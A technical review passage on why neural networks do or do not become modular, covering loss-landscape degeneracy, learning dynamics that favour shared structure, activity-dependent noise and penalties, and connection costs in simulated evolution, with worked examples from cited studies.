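Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the 2022 project on modularity, later helped develop the most detailed argument that modular networks are flatter, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a free direction as a way to change the weights without changing the network's outputs on the training data. The more free directions a solution has, the lower its learning coefficient tends to be. The argument depends on the fact that free directions can interfere with one another.

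Suppose a network has three weights and its loss is w₁². At the minimum, w₂ and w₃ can vary independently, so there are two degrees of freedom. Now suppose the network has two weights and its loss is w₁²w₂². The loss is zero only when at least one weight is zero, so the zero-loss settings form a cross. The cross is one-dimensional, even though either weight can change on its own from (0, 0) without raising the loss.

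Bushnaq and colleagues apply this to a network with two modules, each with its own inputs and outputs. If the modules are not connected, a change inside one cannot affect which directions are free in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. If some units in the first module feed into the second, a change in the first is sure not to interfere with the second's freedom only if it keeps those units' values the same. Each such unit adds a constraint, so the total freedom is likely to be lower.

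Strong connections between modules remove more freedom than weak ones. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that a connection weaker than about the square root of ε has no effect on the count, and that above this threshold a connection's effect grows with the logarithm of its strength. If ε is one millionth, the threshold is 0.001, and two connections of strength 0.01 remove about as much freedom as one of strength 0.1.

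They present this as a heuristic argument that holds only if all else is equal. The main gap, which they acknowledge, is that the count holds the weights between modules fixed. Changing those weights might open up further free directions, and they have no estimate of how many. They also accept that mixed solutions may far outnumber modular ones and that the flattest solution may be mixed, although they know of no compelling reason why it would be.

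A little direct evidence comes from the AI Safety Camp project, which reported in 2022 that modular solutions to a small image task seemed to be flatter than non-modular ones. The task was to classify patterns in the left and right halves of an image and then combine the two answers. The researchers gave no figures and said that more replications would be very valuable. Even a solid correlation would leave the cause unclear, since the modular networks might have been flatter because they used fewer units, for example.

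### One module or two

On the face of it, dividing a network into modules should reduce its freedom. A network's internals can change in many ways as long as its outputs stay the same, but dividing it in two adds the requirement that the signals passing between the halves stay the same as well. An earlier and simpler version of the argument held that modular networks should have a lot of freedom because each module's internals can change in many ways without changing its outputs. That reasoning also applies to an undivided network, which can be treated as a single module.

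A small linear network makes the objection more precise. It has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases. Its outputs should equal its inputs, which are independent and have equal variance. The first layer can blend the inputs in any reversible way if the second layer reverses the blend. Four numbers specify the blend, so the solutions form a four-dimensional surface in the eight-dimensional space of weights. The learning coefficient is therefore (8 − 4)/2 = 2 at every solution.

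Separate solutions, in which each hidden unit carries one input, can differ only in how much they scale each of the two inputs, so they form a thin slice of the surface. They have the same learning coefficient as the mixed solutions around them. They are also no flatter by a finer measure, the average rise in loss over all directions. This average is lowest when the first layer only rotates or reflects the inputs, treated as coordinates in a plane. A 45-degree rotation mixes the inputs thoroughly but is exactly as flat as no rotation.

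There are also many more ways to mix the inputs than to separate them. With two inputs, if every angle of rotation is equally likely, only about 1.3% of rotations keep the inputs separate enough that the unwanted weights in the first layer are smaller than 0.01. Rotating four inputs involves six independent angles, and rotating 100 involves 4,950, each of which is another way for the channels to mix. The separate solutions in this example are no flatter than the mixed ones, so flatness does not make up for their rarity.

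Nonlinear functions remove much of this freedom. To compute a curved function of x₁ alone, a network generally needs units that respond only to x₁, or it has to cancel the effects of other inputs. Mixing is therefore harmless in layers that only pass information along, but it can require extra units or reduce accuracy in layers that compute nonlinear functions. If flatness favours separation anywhere, it probably does so in these nonlinear layers.

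Even there, a flatness advantage would have to be large enough to offset the number of mixed solutions. In the networks where Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias, a 10²⁵-fold advantage for the simplest functions was too small to offset the number of complex ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument gives some reason to expect each modular solution to have an advantage, but without an estimate of how many modular and mixed solutions there are, it cannot show that modular solutions take up more of the total volume.

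Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that modular solutions can be hard to find because they are rare, even when they are better. McKay (2018) studied a problem designed to encourage modularity and found that modular solutions were relatively rare, even though cutting the links between modules often improved a good non-modular solution. The search tended to miss these better modular designs even though they were often close by. Gradient descent searches differently and might have found them more easily.

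*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) suggests another way to look for parts in a mixed network. Its method searches for components of the weights that affect the output on some inputs but can be removed without changing it on others. Such a component may be spread across many units and have no clear boundary in the wiring. So a network could be made of parts that work on different inputs and still have a low Q.

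### When separation saves weights and when sharing does

One might still expect separation to be simpler because it needs fewer connections. That depends on how much the tasks have in common.

Suppose two tasks each have 20 inputs of their own and need two hidden layers of eight units and one output. Without biases, a channel for one task has 20 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 8 = 232 weights, so two separate channels have 464. A fully connected network with the same units has 40 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 2 = 928 weights, twice as many.

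Now suppose that both tasks use the same 20 inputs and need the same eight intermediate results from them, as two visual tasks might both need to detect edges. Two separate channels still have 464 weights. A network that computes the eight results once and passes them to a separate second layer for each task has 160 + 2 × 72 = 304 weights. Sharing would save another 160 weights for each further task that needs the same results.

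The network with 304 weights is still partly modular, with a common first layer followed by two channels. But it is less decomposable than two completely separate channels, because any change to the common layer affects both tasks. If training did minimise the number of weights in use, networks would share the computation their tasks have in common and keep the rest separate. A model trained on many related tasks could then share a great deal of computation between them.

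Neither count shows that gradient training would find the smaller layout. A fully connected network has all 928 weights, even if some are zero. Keeping the channels separate requires 464 of them to be zero, which is as exact a requirement as any other value. If moving one of these weights away from zero changes the outputs, that weight is not free to vary. So needing fewer connections does not automatically make the separated solution flatter.

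Sharing is more directly connected to flatness. In a network with 16 units in its first hidden layer, the two visual tasks can share eight units and leave the other eight inactive. The 160 weights leading into the inactive units can then change slightly without affecting the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly argue that the fewer independent variables a network computes, the flatter it is. *The Neural Race Reduction* also finds an implicit bias towards shared representations, but explains it in terms of learning speed.

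### Simple solutions that fail out-of-distribution

A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to separate its inputs in a way that hurts it later. In 2020, Shah and colleagues warned that a strong bias towards simple features could make networks ignore other useful ones. Teney and colleagues tested this with images that combined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, either half was enough to give the right answer, but in the tests only one half was informative and the other was random. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, they did no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

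A network that ignores the photograph keeps one input completely separate from its output, but this separation does not help when the digit stops being informative. The equivalent in the thermometer example is reading only the second thermometer, the one that later moves. Teney and colleagues could shift their networks towards the photograph by changing the nonlinear function, but with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the digit.

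*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a very small network can solve a task that took evolution millions of years to solve, it has probably found a superficial cue specific to the dataset. The paper uses small networks to detect such cues before training a larger one.

What counts as the simple solution also depends on the data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examined language models that could learn a grammatical rule based on either word order or sentence structure, and found that the training data determine which rule the simplicity bias favours. The structural rule tended to appear later in training, and only in some runs.

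Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will stop using a simple rule. For each rule, they add the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to correct its errors on the training data. Only the second number grows with the dataset. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The second rule has the lower total only once there are more than 3,000 examples.

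Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. When colour was an easy but less accurate cue, more data moved networks from colour to the digit's shape, the reliable feature. When the images instead carried small watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did but took more memorising, more data eventually moved networks away from shape. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. That is impressive, but the researchers estimated a rule's description length from how quickly networks learn it, so the result is better evidence about what networks find easy to learn than about short descriptions in general.

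By this account, more data can favour a more complex solution only if that solution fits the training data better. If two thermometers always agree during training, a rule that reads one has the same error as a rule that reads the other, so more examples add the same number of bits to each rule's total. The simpler rule is still favoured, even if it relies on the thermometer that will be moved after training.

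## Whether shared structure is learned first

How quickly a network learns something may affect whether training selects it, regardless of its description length. A part of the network that helps on many examples receives similar gradients from all of them, so it should grow faster than a part that helps on only one. Once these reusable parts have reduced the loss, there is less error left for other parts to correct. If reusable parts were also separate parts, training would favour modularity without any signal from OOD data. There is good evidence that shared structure is often learned earlier, but much less evidence that it ends up separate.

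### Gradients that reinforce one another

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) describes the mechanism for ordinary gradient descent. The overall gradient combines the gradients from each example. Gradients that point the same way add up, unlike those that point in unrelated directions, so training moves fastest in directions that help many examples at once.

Suppose there are two training examples, and the network can improve on each in two equally good ways. One way helps only that example, and the other helps both. Adding the two gradients gives

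g = g₁ + 2g₁₂ + g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the parts that help one example and g₁₂ is the part that helps both. The step is twice as large in the common direction.

Chatterjee tested whether networks learn shared structure first by shuffling the labels of some MNIST training images. The network eventually fitted the data perfectly, even when all the labels were shuffled, but it learned correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. A second experiment limited each image's influence by clipping, for each weight, the most extreme per-example gradients in every minibatch of 100. When Chatterjee clipped at least the two highest and two lowest values, the network could still learn the common pattern, but it largely stopped memorising the mislabelled images, and training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels.

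These were small, fully connected networks trained on an easy dataset. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes later support from larger image classifiers, but also quotes a more extensive study that found the connection between aligned gradients and generalization "complicated". This mechanism also need not produce modularity, because a common direction is a pattern of weight changes that can involve every unit in the network.

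### How fast each pattern grows

Jarvis and colleagues calculated the head start exactly for a family of tasks that includes the object-finding agent's task. A dataset in this family has n two-valued features and N = 2ⁿ items, one for each combination of features. Each item's input contains its features, which many items share, and kx copies of an on-off signal of size r that is unique to that item. Some outputs copy shared features, such as the agent's turns. The others are ky copies of a signal, also of size r, that identifies the individual item. These represent routines that the agent has memorised for particular objects.

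Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding and learning a part of the dataset that has lower rank than the whole. Rank is the number of independent patterns in the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and outputs. With three features, the whole dataset has rank eight, but the part with only shared inputs and outputs has rank three. A systematic network must learn this part in isolation, so that item-specific inputs don't affect the shared outputs and shared inputs don't affect the item-specific outputs.

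They studied a linear network with one hidden layer that starts from small random weights. What such a network computes can be divided into modes, each of which links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs. The modes grow independently, and the strength a of each at time t is

a(t) = a\* / [1 − (1 − a\*/a₀) e^(−2λt/τ)]

Here a₀ is the mode's starting strength, a\* is its final strength, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The growth rate depends on λ, which measures how strongly the training data express the mode. A mode grows exponentially at first, then levels off at a\*. The family has three kinds of mode, with these values of λ:

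- √((N + kx·r²)(N + ky·r²)) / N for a feature that is also one of the shared outputs
- √((N + kx·r²)·ky·r²) / N for a feature that is not
- √(kx·ky)·r² / N for the remaining differences between individual items

With three features and kx = ky = r = 1, these come to 1.125, 0.375 and 0.125. The middle value occurs only if at least one feature is missing from the shared outputs. The first kind of mode grows nine times as fast as the last. If both start at 0.001, the fast mode reaches half its final strength after about 3.1τ and the slow one after about 27.6τ. By the time the fast mode is 99.9% complete, the slow one has only reached about 0.005.

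The head start grows with the number of items that share a feature. With ten features and the other settings unchanged, the fast mode would grow 1,025 times as fast as the slow one.

### The fast mode is a mixture

The mode for a shared feature also includes the objects' individual signals. If the agent's first turn depends only on whether the object is large or small, the separated solution gives the size input a weight of 1 and the individual signals a weight of 0. The fast mode ends with a weight of 8/9 on size and 1/9, with the appropriate sign, on each object's own signal. The two contributions add up to the right answer for every object.

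Chatterjee's explanation applies here. All eight objects push the size weight in a consistent direction, while only one object pushes each individual weight, so the size weight grows eight times as much. But gradient descent adds up the pushes, so the weaker ones still have an effect. The fast mode also connects size to the outputs that identify individual objects. An ordinary linear network can connect shared inputs to shared outputs only by strengthening this mode, which also strengthens the two unwanted links. Jarvis and colleagues' proof that such a network fails on every dataset in the family depends on this.

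How much this matters in practice depends on the dataset. The item-specific share of a shared output is kx·r²/(N + kx·r²), which is one ninth here. It would be more than half if the individual signals were three times as large, and less than a thousandth with ten features. Under Jarvis and colleagues' definition, any nonzero share is a failure, so their result does not mean that ordinary networks always generalize badly. If a network trains on a balanced set of four of the eight objects, the item-specific share is one fifth, and its output on the other four objects would be about 0.8 times the right answer, still enough to choose the correct turn.

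A different update rule could remove the unwanted share entirely. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) considers a small linear model in which each example has its own gradient direction and one common to all. Using the median of the examples' gradients instead of their sum eliminates the individual directions. In the object task, this rule would give size a weight of 1, because only one of the eight objects affects each individual weight. But for the same reason, it would never learn the outputs that identify individual objects, whereas ordinary gradient descent learns both kinds of output and mixes them.

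Built-in modules change the result by blocking the unwanted links, although separating only the outputs still lets item-specific inputs affect the shared ones.

### Reading three digits

Jarvis and colleagues checked whether nonlinear networks behave similarly. They placed three handwritten digits side by side to make numbers from 0 to 999. The network had 30 outputs for the separate digits, ten for each position, and 1,000 more outputs, one for each full number. The digit outputs are the shared part of the task, because the same digit occurs in many numbers.

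One convolutional network used the same layers for both sets of outputs. A second had two parallel branches, one for each set, with half as many filters in each branch. Over ten runs, the branched network's error on the digit outputs fell to nearly zero on both training and test images. The shared-layer network generalized equally well at first, but by the end of training it did far worse on the digits in test images. As it learned the whole-number labels, its shared layers became less suitable for reading digits in new combinations.

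The divided network did worse on the training data, where its error on the whole-number outputs stalled at about 0.4 of the initial value, however long training continued. Those outputs apparently required the features that the other branch had learned, although having only half the filters may also have kept the error high. On this task, at least, the training loss favored mixing the two computations.

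### A race that favours sharing

*The Neural Race Reduction* extends this analysis to networks in which a task can take several pathways. Each task takes an input from one of M sources and produces one of M kinds of output, so there are M² possible routes. For each route, gates switch on only the input and output layers it needs. The hidden layer in the middle can serve all the routes, or different parts of it can serve different routes.

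All these arrangements can fit the training data perfectly, but they learn at different speeds. If P routes share part of the hidden layer, the weights in that part learn at a rate proportional to P, and the input and output weights learn at a rate proportional to √P. With ten sources and ten kinds of output, a hidden layer shared by all 100 routes has a speed factor 100 times that of one reserved for a single route. When a network contains both, the shared one reduces the error first and leaves little for the other to learn.

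Learning shared structure first can produce OOD generalization without any reward for it. In tests on MNIST digits with 10,000 possible routes and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,600, once training covered about 40% of the routes, the networks also did well on the rest. This generalization also depended on small initial weights. Networks that started with large weights fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the others.

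However, the separate input and output layers were there from the start, and the researchers set the gates by hand. Training added a common core rather than a separate module for each task.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks, whose units switch on and off by themselves. For each network, they looked for a gated linear network that gave the same outputs throughout training. In one task, either a straight boundary or a more complicated nonlinear rule could separate the two classes. The ReLU network learned whichever took less time to learn, which was the nonlinear rule when the gap between the classes was small. Speed of learning can therefore outweigh a preference for simple functions.

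In a second task, the network had to output the properties of an item in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The ReLU network behaved like four overlapping pathways, whereas a modular network would have a separate pathway for each context. The pathways for context-specific properties were each active in two contexts but produced outputs for all three, and other pathways learned to cancel the resulting errors. Jarvis and colleagues call the result "not strictly modular or disentangled", though still structured and reusable. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the tendency toward this structure.

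If a network learns shared structure first, we can expect some of its computation to serve many tasks. Because many tasks depend on this computation, it may well have more connections to the rest of the network, so we can't infer that it has few. We also can't infer that changing one pathway would be safe, because in the three-context task, disturbing one pathway would leave errors that the others no longer cancelled.

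A network can also learn the private part of a task before the part shared with other tasks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining an easy private part with a harder part shared by eight tasks. The easy part was to read one bit, and the harder part was to check whether an odd number of three bits were on. On the task the paper examines, the network reached 80% on the private part after 750 steps and on the shared part after 12,550. This was a single run, but it shows that a difference in difficulty can outweigh an eightfold advantage in sharing.

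### When the factors arrive already separated

Perhaps these networks mix things only because their inputs or outputs are already mixed. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, avoided mixed inputs by giving their networks a horizontal and a vertical position through separate input units. The networks had to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical position, but left out all the combinations inside one square region.

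The networks largely failed inside that region. They often drew several spots, as if overlaying training images with the right horizontal position on others with the right vertical position. This happened with several ways of coding the positions. Measurements of the internal layers showed that the two factors became more mixed toward the output, so standard training did not preserve the separation the networks had from the start.

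Liang and colleagues found two remedies. The first gave each position its own set of two-dimensional filters and added penalties that kept these filters simple. Without the penalties, the network still drew badly in the missing region. The second added training images of single stripes, each showing only a horizontal or vertical position. The data needed for 90% accuracy then grew roughly in proportion to the width of the image, instead of its cube. Training on stripes directly rewarded the network for drawing each factor by itself, which training on the original images did not.

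A network can also combine factors successfully without separate wiring. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers networks whose internal activity is a sum of one contribution per factor, such as one for "red" plus one for "square". If these contributions are linearly independent, a linear classifier needs to train on only two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 20 of the 100 combinations. Because the contributions are directions in the network's activity, they may all involve the same units.

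### Whether the early structure lasts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how such directions change during training. They measured the direction from "circle" to "square" separately for red and blue objects and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. A similarity of 1 means the network represents shape in the same direction for both colours.

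In their two-layer linear network, the similarity typically rises above its final value and then falls. The final value is

(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

where ν₁ is the strength of the combined shape-and-colour pattern in the inputs, relative to the pattern for shape alone, and ν₂ is the same ratio in the targets. If both are 0.25, the similarity ends at 0.6. With very small initial weights, it first comes close to 1 and can stay there for a long time. Someone who examined the network during that period would overestimate how cleanly it will separate shape from colour in the end. If the targets contain no combined pattern, the final value is 1 and there is no such decline. Small image networks also reached higher peaks when they started from smaller weights, as the theory predicts.

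More training therefore may not make shared structure cleaner, and it can't determine what the training data leave undetermined. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) shows this with networks that learn facts about relations between invented entities. Under each rule, one relation always has the same effect as two others in succession, much as a step northeast equals a step north and a step east. When the training facts determined the rules, the networks learned the better-supported ones earlier. This head start was smaller in deeper networks. The slowest of 16 rules took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest in the shallowest networks, but only 1.2 times as long in the deepest.

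In another experiment, the networks saw all three relations, but never in a combination that tied the third to the other two. Many settings of the weights fitted every fact but implied different rules. Rydel added a single fact connecting the third relation to the others and continued training for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data). The two deeper kinds of network then got 100% of the withheld cases right, compared with about 3% for identical copies trained for just as long without the extra fact.

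## Penalties and noise that separate computations

Developers rarely train a network on its error alone. Many add a penalty on the size of the weights or the activity of the units, and many add noise, most often through dropout, which switches off units at random. These additions can raise the training loss of a network that mixes its computations. If a network separates its computations as a result, and then copes better with new combinations of inputs, that improvement is a by-product.

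### Noise that grows with activity

The clearest demonstration uses the four-function task, in which a fully connected network has to map each of four inputs to its own output. Qian and colleagues trained networks on this task while adding random noise to the activity of every hidden unit. The noise averaged zero, and its variance was

σ²|h|^α

Here h is the unit's activity, σ sets the overall strength of the noise (0.1 in the main experiments), and α sets how the noise depends on activity. With α = 0, the amount of noise doesn't depend on activity (additive noise). With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, roughly as in some biological neurons (Poisson noise). With α = 2, the standard deviation grows in proportion to activity (multiplicative noise).

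The networks developed mixed solutions without noise or with additive noise. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, their wiring divided into four channels, one for each input.

The effect of α is easiest to work out for a network with one hidden layer. Noise η in hidden unit j changes output i by w_ij η, where w_ij is the weight between them. The noise in different units is independent and averages zero, so products of different units' noise disappear on average. The noise therefore adds a simple term to the expected squared error:

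excess loss = σ² Σⱼ |hⱼ|^α Σᵢ w_ij²

Each unit's penalty is its activity raised to the power α, multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The penalty is part of the error on the training examples, so gradient descent reduces it too.

With α = 0, the penalty does not depend on the activity and equals σ² times the sum of squared outgoing weights, which is an L2 penalty (weight decay). Rotating the hidden activity mixes the channels but leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty is the same for separate and mixed channels.

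A layer of two linear units shows what happens for other values of α. In the separate version, the units carry x₁ and x₂. In the mixed version, they carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outputs unblend them. Each unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both versions, so the excess loss, in multiples of σ², is as follows:

| Noise | Separate, inputs (1, 0) | Mixed, inputs (1, 0) | Separate, inputs (1, 1) | Mixed, inputs (1, 1) |
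|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplicative noise makes no difference here either. Poisson noise favours separation when only one input is active, but mixing when both are equally strong. If both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mixed version's penalty is about 6% lower on average. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that, in linear networks, Poisson noise separated the channels when each training example had only one nonzero input, while multiplicative noise with ordinary inputs did not.

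### Why nonlinear units matter

Noise that depends on activity therefore favours separation when the network also has to compute curved functions, but not by itself. The likely reason is that mixed units have to cancel unwanted inputs when they compute a curved function, though Qian and colleagues could not solve the nonlinear case exactly. Suppose two contributions that depend on x₂ reach the first output as +5 and −5. They add up to zero, but multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 gives each a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in the two is independent, so it does not cancel, and it produces an expected squared error of 0.5 that a channel without x₂ would avoid.

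Additive noise is easier for a network to counteract than Poisson or multiplicative noise. A ReLU network can double a unit's activity and halve its outgoing weights without changing its output, which cuts the effect of additive noise on the squared error to a quarter. The same change halves the effect of Poisson noise and leaves the effect of multiplicative noise unchanged.

Modularity also depends on the shape of the nonlinear function. Qian and colleagues used leaky ReLU units, which pass on a tenth of any negative total instead of replacing it with zero. When they switched to tanh or sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the networks became less modular. Their approximate formula predicts this because it multiplies the penalty for mixing by the squared slope of the nonlinear function, which is close to zero where the function is flat. Tanh units are also nearly linear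 for small inputs, where the penalty disappears for the reason above.

Qian and colleagues found that, in small networks, stronger noise made the four channels more distinct but also increased the error on test data, even with the noise switched off. The two effects were roughly balanced at σ = 0.1.

### A penalty without the noise

If noise acts through the excess loss, a developer should be able to add that term directly to the objective and leave out the noise. Qian and colleagues did this with a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the activity of the unit it comes from, then sums over all layers. They ignored how noise in one layer would propagate through later ones, but the penalty still separated the channels for both α = 1 and α = 2.

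Penalising activity alone also separated them, but it left some units that never became active. The combined penalty avoids this because a unit with small outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty when active, so it can be used again later. A plain L2 penalty produced no separation. An L1 penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, made the wiring very sparse but did not clearly divide it into channels.

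Dropout resembles multiplicative noise. If a unit with activity h drops out with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph². Qian and colleagues used a 5% rate, which is equivalent by this measure to multiplicative noise with σ of about 0.22. Their networks again developed separate channels. This is one reason an ordinary training technique might sometimes favour modularity, even though the developer adopted it for another purpose.

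The penalty allowed mixing that the task required. In one test, two of the four functions depended on a blend of inputs 2 and 3. The network blended these inputs in its first layer and kept four separate channels from then on. When the task required blending two of the outputs, the network kept the channels separate until the last layer.

### Training data have to reveal what is irrelevant

The noise favors dropping x₂ from the first channel only if the first function doesn't depend on x₂ and the training data show this. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed before the channels separated grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

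They explain this by considering slopes. To establish that an output does not depend on an input, a flexible learner has to compare examples that are close together in all their inputs. Let D be the number of inputs, L the range of each, and Δ the distance over which the functions are nearly straight. The number of examples needed is then roughly

N\* ≈ βD(L/Δ)ᴰ

where β is a factor above 1 that allows for the functions not being exactly straight. If L is five times Δ, this gives 50β examples for two inputs, 2,500β for four and about 3.1 million β for eight. A learner that knew in advance which input belonged to which output could learn each function by itself, with about as many examples as a single function requires.

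Examples dense enough to reveal the separation leave few combinations of familiar values untried, at least within the region they cover, which limits the OOD benefit. Qian and colleagues tested new combinations only in networks with ready-made channels, so they did not show that networks separated by noise or a penalty do better out-of-distribution. With enough training data, networks trained with their penalty did have a lower error than L2-trained networks when noise was added at test time, and this advantage appeared together with the modular wiring.

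When the data don't determine which input is relevant, the penalties and noise usually added to training can favour the wrong solution. In the thermometer example, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. An L2 penalty selects (½, ½), the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Independent multiplicative noise on the two readings also favours (½, ½), because averaging the readings reduces the noise. An L1 penalty is the same for (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), so it doesn't favour the separated solution either.

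### When missing combinations favour mixing

Which combinations of inputs are missing can matter more than how closely the inputs are correlated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact condition for modularity in networks that must reproduce several variables using linear units whose activity cannot be negative. Among the networks that do this perfectly, it considers the one with the lowest total penalty on squared activity and squared weights.

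A unit that carries a variable with negative values needs a bias large enough to keep its activity at or above zero. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Two separate units carry x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1, while a mixed unit carries x₁ + x₂ + b, where b has to offset the lowest sum in the data. The average squared activity is the variance of the variables plus the squared biases, and the variance is the same for both arrangements.

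If some example has both variables at −1, the mixed unit's bias b has to be 2. Its squared bias is then 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for the separate units, so separation has the lower penalty. If the two variables are never low together and their lowest sum is −1.2, the mixed unit's squared bias is 1.44, and mixing has the lower penalty. The penalties are equal when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

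In the full theory, a network separates the variables whenever the data contain every combination of their extreme values, even if the variables are correlated. A plot of such data reaches all the corners of a rectangle. Some datasets with missing corners also lead to separation, and these can be identified from the exact condition. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one example switched the best solution from separate to mixed. The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty, so only the activity cost causes the separation. This agrees with the finding that plain L2 did not separate the four channels.

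This result weakens the case that penalties will produce OOD benefits. Separate processing would be most useful for combinations that training leaves out, but if those combinations are extreme, leaving them out can give the mixed solution a smaller penalty. By this reasoning, an activity penalty could well have favoured mixing on the same-sign data that Qian and colleagues used to test ready-made channels.

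Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks, where their proof does not apply. In one task, each image had a single lit pixel, and a ReLU network had to report which of nine regions contained it and where in that region it was. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, the network used separate units for the two answers, but only with penalties on activity and weights. Removing corner combinations from the training data made units increasingly mix the two answers, but removing the diagonal did not. Introducing correlations without removing corners caused less mixing than removing them.

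A few examples of the missing combinations can be enough to keep the computations separate. In another simulation, a network had to track both its own position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in one of two fixed places. The network used separate units for the two kinds of information unless every room had the fixed reward places. However, the theory assumes that the network must reproduce every example perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues found that a network ignores very rare combinations if it can lower its penalty by making some errors.

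### L1 penalties and five related tasks

Penalties on weights can also cause specialization, especially if they push weights all the way to zero. For an L1 penalty of strength 0.001, the push towards zero is 0.001 however small the weight. For an L2 penalty of the same strength, the push is 0.002 times the weight, so it almost disappears as the weight approaches zero. An L1 penalty therefore removes weights that do little to reduce the error, while L2 mostly makes them smaller.

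Shi and colleagues tested this with networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Each network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learned five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The researchers measured or estimated how much silencing each weight would change each calculation.

They combined the results into a score, M, based on the weights that mattered most. For a single weight, let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of its importance that belong to the five calculations. Its specialization is

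(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

which is 0 if all five shares are equal and 1 if the weight matters for only one calculation. A weight with shares of 80% and 20% for two calculations gets 0.6. M is the average over the selected weights, with more important weights counting for more.

After 5,000 epochs, the median M for the last set of hidden-layer weights was 0.277 with no penalty and 0.883 with an L1 penalty of strength 5 on the researchers' scale. Each figure comes from 30 runs. Doubling the penalty to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. At strength 5, an L2 penalty produced less specialization in the later layers than the L1 penalty did, and left larger groups of weights important for each calculation.

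The first set of weights stayed much less specialized, perhaps because the calculations need some of the same information about a and b, and sharing it uses fewer weights. An L1 penalty can therefore encourage sharing in early layers and separation in later ones.

Training with an L1 penalty also made parts of the network easier to isolate. Without the penalty, a part that Shi and colleagues extracted for one calculation did not fully preserve it. With a penalty of 5, the extracted part used far fewer weights and performed almost as well as the whole network. But recombining extracted parts to compute a(a + b) worked to some extent even without the penalty.

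### Connection costs in evolution

Simulated evolution provides an earlier and especially clear case of modularity as a by-product. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether a cost for connections could produce modular networks in an unchanging environment. The networks received an eight-pixel image and had to decide whether its left and right halves each contained a target pattern. In one treatment, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so that accuracy mattered more.

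After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score (Q) was 0.42 with the penalty on connections and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into modules separated the left and right inputs in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. Many non-modular networks also solved the task perfectly, so selection for accuracy alone did little to move the population away from them. But the accurate networks with the lowest penalty were modular, so the penalty moved the population towards them.

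The networks that had evolved with the cost also adapted faster to a task they had not been selected for. Clune and colleagues changed the question from whether both halves contained a pattern to whether either half did. Networks evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for the others. When the question changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5. The networks adapted through further selection rather than succeeding immediately on unfamiliar inputs, but this faster adaptation was not the reason they had first become modular.

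In Sober's terms, there was selection for a low connection penalty and selection of modular networks. Clune and colleagues consider calling modularity a "spandrel", the biological term for a trait that emerges as a by-product of selection for another, but point out that it also helped networks adapt. Modularity may have helped on the original task too, since the median network with the penalty answered every case correctly and the median network without it got 98% right. Clune and colleagues suggest that mutations in a modular network do less damage because their effects stay within one part, and that smaller networks have fewer weights to optimise.

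Later simulations produced more such by-products. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a connection cost led to modules made of smaller modules, and this hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the researchers accounted for modularity. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved networks of simple logical units with noise. The networks developed error correction and modularity at the same time. This result inspired the later noise experiments with gradient training.

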